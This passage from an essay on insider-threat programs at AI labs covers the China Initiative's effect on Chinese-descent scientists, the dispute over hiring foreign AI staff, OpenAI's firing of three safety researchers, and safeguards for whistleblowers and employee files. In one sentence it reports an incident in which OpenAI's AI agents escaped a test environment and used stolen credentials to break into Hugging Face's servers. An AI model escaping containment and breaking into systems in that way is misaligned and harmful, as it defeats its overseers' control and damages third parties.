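| Counseling | Labs commonly list mental health support among their benefits | US federal agencies run employee assistance programs |
| Law-enforcement liaison | OpenAI and Anthropic have hired from US intelligence and law enforcement | Cleared contractors have contacts among DCSA's counterintelligence agents |

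Labs may offer more than they advertise, and they have good reasons not to publish the details of home security. But they have no such reason to hide a promise not to punish people, since it works only if employees know about it.

Even with all eight parts in place, Dana couldn't be sure her parents were safe. She would have a lawyer, some money and colleagues who know what is happening, and the stranger would have lost the secrecy he relied on. He might then give up, or the police might visit again.

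### What suspicion did to scientists of Chinese descent

A program like this depends on whether employees with families abroad believe the lab is on their side. The US government's recent experience shows how easily an employer can lose that trust.

From November 2018 to February 2022, the Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a program to prosecute economic espionage and related crimes that benefited China. The department never published a complete list of cases, so MIT Technology Review compiled its own in late 2021. It found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In many of the others, prosecutors accused academics of failing to disclose ties to China when they applied for grants. About three quarters of the defendants had not been convicted by then, partly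 because many were in China, beyond the reach of American courts.

Two academic cases show how much an accused researcher's situation depended on the employer. When prosecutors charged Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, with hiding his links to a Chinese university, Tennessee suspended him without pay and later fired him. A judge acquitted him in September 2021, and he eventually got his job back. In January 2021, prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, of similar omissions. MIT paid for his defense, and prosecutors dropped the case a year later. Researchers elsewhere could see how each university treated its employee before the charges had been tested in court.

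The department also counted the prosecution of a real spy, Xu Yanjun, as part of the initiative, although Belgian authorities had arrested him in April 2018, months before it began. Xu was an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, and in November 2021 a jury convicted him of conspiring to steal aircraft engine technology from GE Aviation and other companies. The case succeeded largely because a China-born GE engineer, whom Xu's side had invited to China, cooperated with the FBI. The engineer would have had less reason to help if he had expected the FBI to treat him as guilty whatever he did.

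Matthew Olsen, then head of the department's National Security Division, said when he ended the initiative that he had seen no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions. But he said that grouping them under one name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. That perception had effects even if he was right about the motives.

The Committee of 100, an organization of prominent Chinese Americans, and the University of Arizona surveyed nearly 2,000 scientists at American universities in 2021. About half of those of Chinese descent reported considerable fear or anxiety that the US government was watching them, compared with about 12 percent of the others. Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72 percent did not feel safe as academic researchers and 61 percent had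 thought about leaving the United States.

People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and both surveys took place while the initiative was in the news. The first survey is harder to dismiss because its comparison group, similar scientists asked the same question at the same time, was much calmer. Thinking about leaving is also easier than leaving, but Xie and colleagues counted departures too. Using the addresses on scientific papers, they found that the number of scientists of Chinese descent leaving the United States rose from about 900 in 2010 to about 2,600 in 2021. The initiative can explain only part of that rise, because China was recruiting hard over those years and the pandemic disrupted many careers.

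Neither survey measured whether people would report an approach from a foreign spy. Someone who already fears FBI surveillance would probably hesitate to call the FBI, which would make her easier to coerce. If so, a program meant to protect American technology from China isolated more of the people Chinese intelligence might target.

### The dispute over foreign-born AI staff

The same argument came up again in October 2026, about AI companies, after authorities arrested OpenAI engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan on October 9. He has pleaded not guilty to bugging a conference room. Pandey (2026) reported in *Saudi OpenAI Employee Arrested After Hidden Recording Device Allegedly Found* that the company dismissed him and said it had no indication that anyone had stolen customer data.

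Three weeks later, advocacy groups warned that foreign nationals at companies such as OpenAI and Google were a threat to national security. They complained that weak federal oversight left trade secrets exposed, according to *Unvetted foreign workers at AI firms raise national security alarms, advocates warn* (Casiano, 2026).

This view has some basis. A government can put pressure on relatives who live under its control in ways it cannot on relatives in the United States. China's 2017 intelligence law also requires its citizens and organizations to support state intelligence work. Of the 29 thefts for foreign beneficiaries that Collins and colleagues studied, 22 benefited someone in the thief's country of birth. A defense contractor needs special permission to give a foreign citizen access to classified files, while an AI lab can show the same person technology that several governments would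 pay a great deal for.

Those who favor continued hiring make a strong case that the United States would lose talent without it. MacroPolo, a research group, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37 percent in the United States. The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reported that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had gone the other way. China is trying to change that with a new visa for scientists and generous grants, while the Trump administration has made it harder for companies to hire from abroad. If American labs dismissed their Chinese researchers, China would gain many of the people it has struggled to attract, and everything they remember from their work, without having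 to offer them incentives.

Nationality is also a poor test of who will betray an employer. Collins and colleagues selected only thefts with foreign beneficiaries, so their 29 cases can't be used to estimate how many foreign-born engineers steal. Ahmad Abouammo, who sold Twitter users' data to Saudi Arabia, was a US citizen. Dana is also a US citizen, so a rule against foreign nationals would not affect her, even though her parents are the kind of relatives the groups might worry about.

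*Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026) proposes a middle course in which labs vet people according to risk and keep recruiting the world's best researchers. This is more sensible than a ban, but much depends on how a lab defines risk. If it looks first at what a job gives access to, and applies the same checks to everyone in that job, an engineer from Shanghai is treated the same as one from Chicago. If it defines risk mostly by birthplace, it is still judging people by their origin and will probably face a discrimination lawsuit.

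Neither side gives much thought to whether employees will report threats. An engineer whose right to stay depends on one employer has more to lose by admitting that someone has threatened her family. Tighter visa rules therefore add to the leverage a foreign government already has over her. Secure immigration status would remove some of that leverage at very little cost to the host government.

### When security rules reach dissenters

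A researcher who sends an internal document to an outsider may be coerced by a spy, careless or a whistleblower. The logs can look the same in all three cases, so a program built to detect coercion will sometimes catch whistleblowers. Staff who believe that catching whistleblowers is the program's real purpose will avoid it even when they need help.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell these situations apart. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026) reported the company's explanation that they had violated its protocols. According to Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" on October 9 and said its investigation had found breaches of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". The company said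 the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not describe what the three had done.

The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in online posts. Korbak wrote that the company told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident, made public in July, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak said "talking to METR" was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes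 OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. Someone can have permission to talk to an evaluator and still send it a document he should have withheld. A company can also enforce a genuine rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for saying little, and the researchers have an obvious interest in their own version. Neither side has published the documents that would settle the dispute. Nobody has publicly suggested that the three were spying or that anyone had coerced them, and it isn't known whether an insider-risk team took part in the investigation.

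The effect on other employees does not depend on who is right. The letter's signatories feared that messages about their dismissal had discouraged open disagreement inside the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that, at the end of October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers. They also asked him to keep one of the company's models paused until independent oversight existed.

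A threatened engineer may conclude that people who mishandle sensitive information lose their jobs, and that the company decides privately what counts as mishandling. If she has already sent a stranger one harmless document, she now has a recent reason to think she might be fired if she confesses. OpenAI did need to protect its information that month, since Alfozan was arrested on the same day it made its statement about the researchers. But that need made it more important for staff to know which rule the three had broken.

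Government programs have had the same trouble. President Obama's 2011 order creating federal insider-threat programs forbids them to target disclosures that whistleblower law protects. In 2015, Senator Chuck Grassley complained that the FBI still had not explained to Congress how its program would distinguish whistleblowers from spies. Moore and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on monitoring and punishment can alienate staff and make insider threats worse, though their small survey did not test that claim.

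### Safeguards for dissent and for the files

A lab can reduce these risks by assigning separate teams to help people who have received threats, hear concerns about the company's conduct, and investigate leaks. If one team does all three, an employee who asks for help must ask the people who might later investigate her. Concerns about the company's conduct should go to the board or to someone outside the company, because they may be about management.

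California already requires part of this. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, but only for employees who work on catastrophic risk and only for reports about that risk. Developers must update the employee who made the report every month and brief senior officers and directors at least every quarter. Federal law also protects anyone who confidentially gives a trade secret to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime. Neither law clearly protects an employee who sends internal material to a private evaluator, which Korbak's work with METR involved. A lab that invites evaluators in should therefore write down what its staff may tell them.

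The decision to dismiss someone who has recently raised a safety concern deserves a second opinion. An outside reviewer could read the evidence in confidence and tell staff only whether the company applied a written rule and whether it treated other people the same way. Such a review would have helped either OpenAI or the three researchers, depending on whose account is accurate. A reviewer whom the company chooses and pays may not convince skeptics, but the reviewer's findings would be more credible than a statement from the company alone.

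Limits on personal data matter just as much. The people who decide Dana's promotion should not see what she tells the support contact about her parents and her debt, and nobody should search it to find the source of a news story. Since 2023, California's privacy law has let employees of large companies ask what personal information their employer holds and has restricted the use of that information for unrelated purposes. A lab could go further and require two people to approve any search of a named employee's messages, as it already does before anyone copies the weights. Each search would also need a written reason that an auditor can check later.

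The support program's files would be very attractive to a thief. An SF-86 contains facts that someone might use in a threat, but a case file would show which threats others had already tried, how the employee reacted and what she feared most. Case notes could therefore identify employees by number rather than name, with the key on a separate system that only two or three people can open. Lawyers or counselors outside the company could hold the most personal details, provided that their security is better than Vastaamo's was. The lab should also delete its notes a fixed time after a case closes, though a court or criminal investigation may require it to keep some longer.
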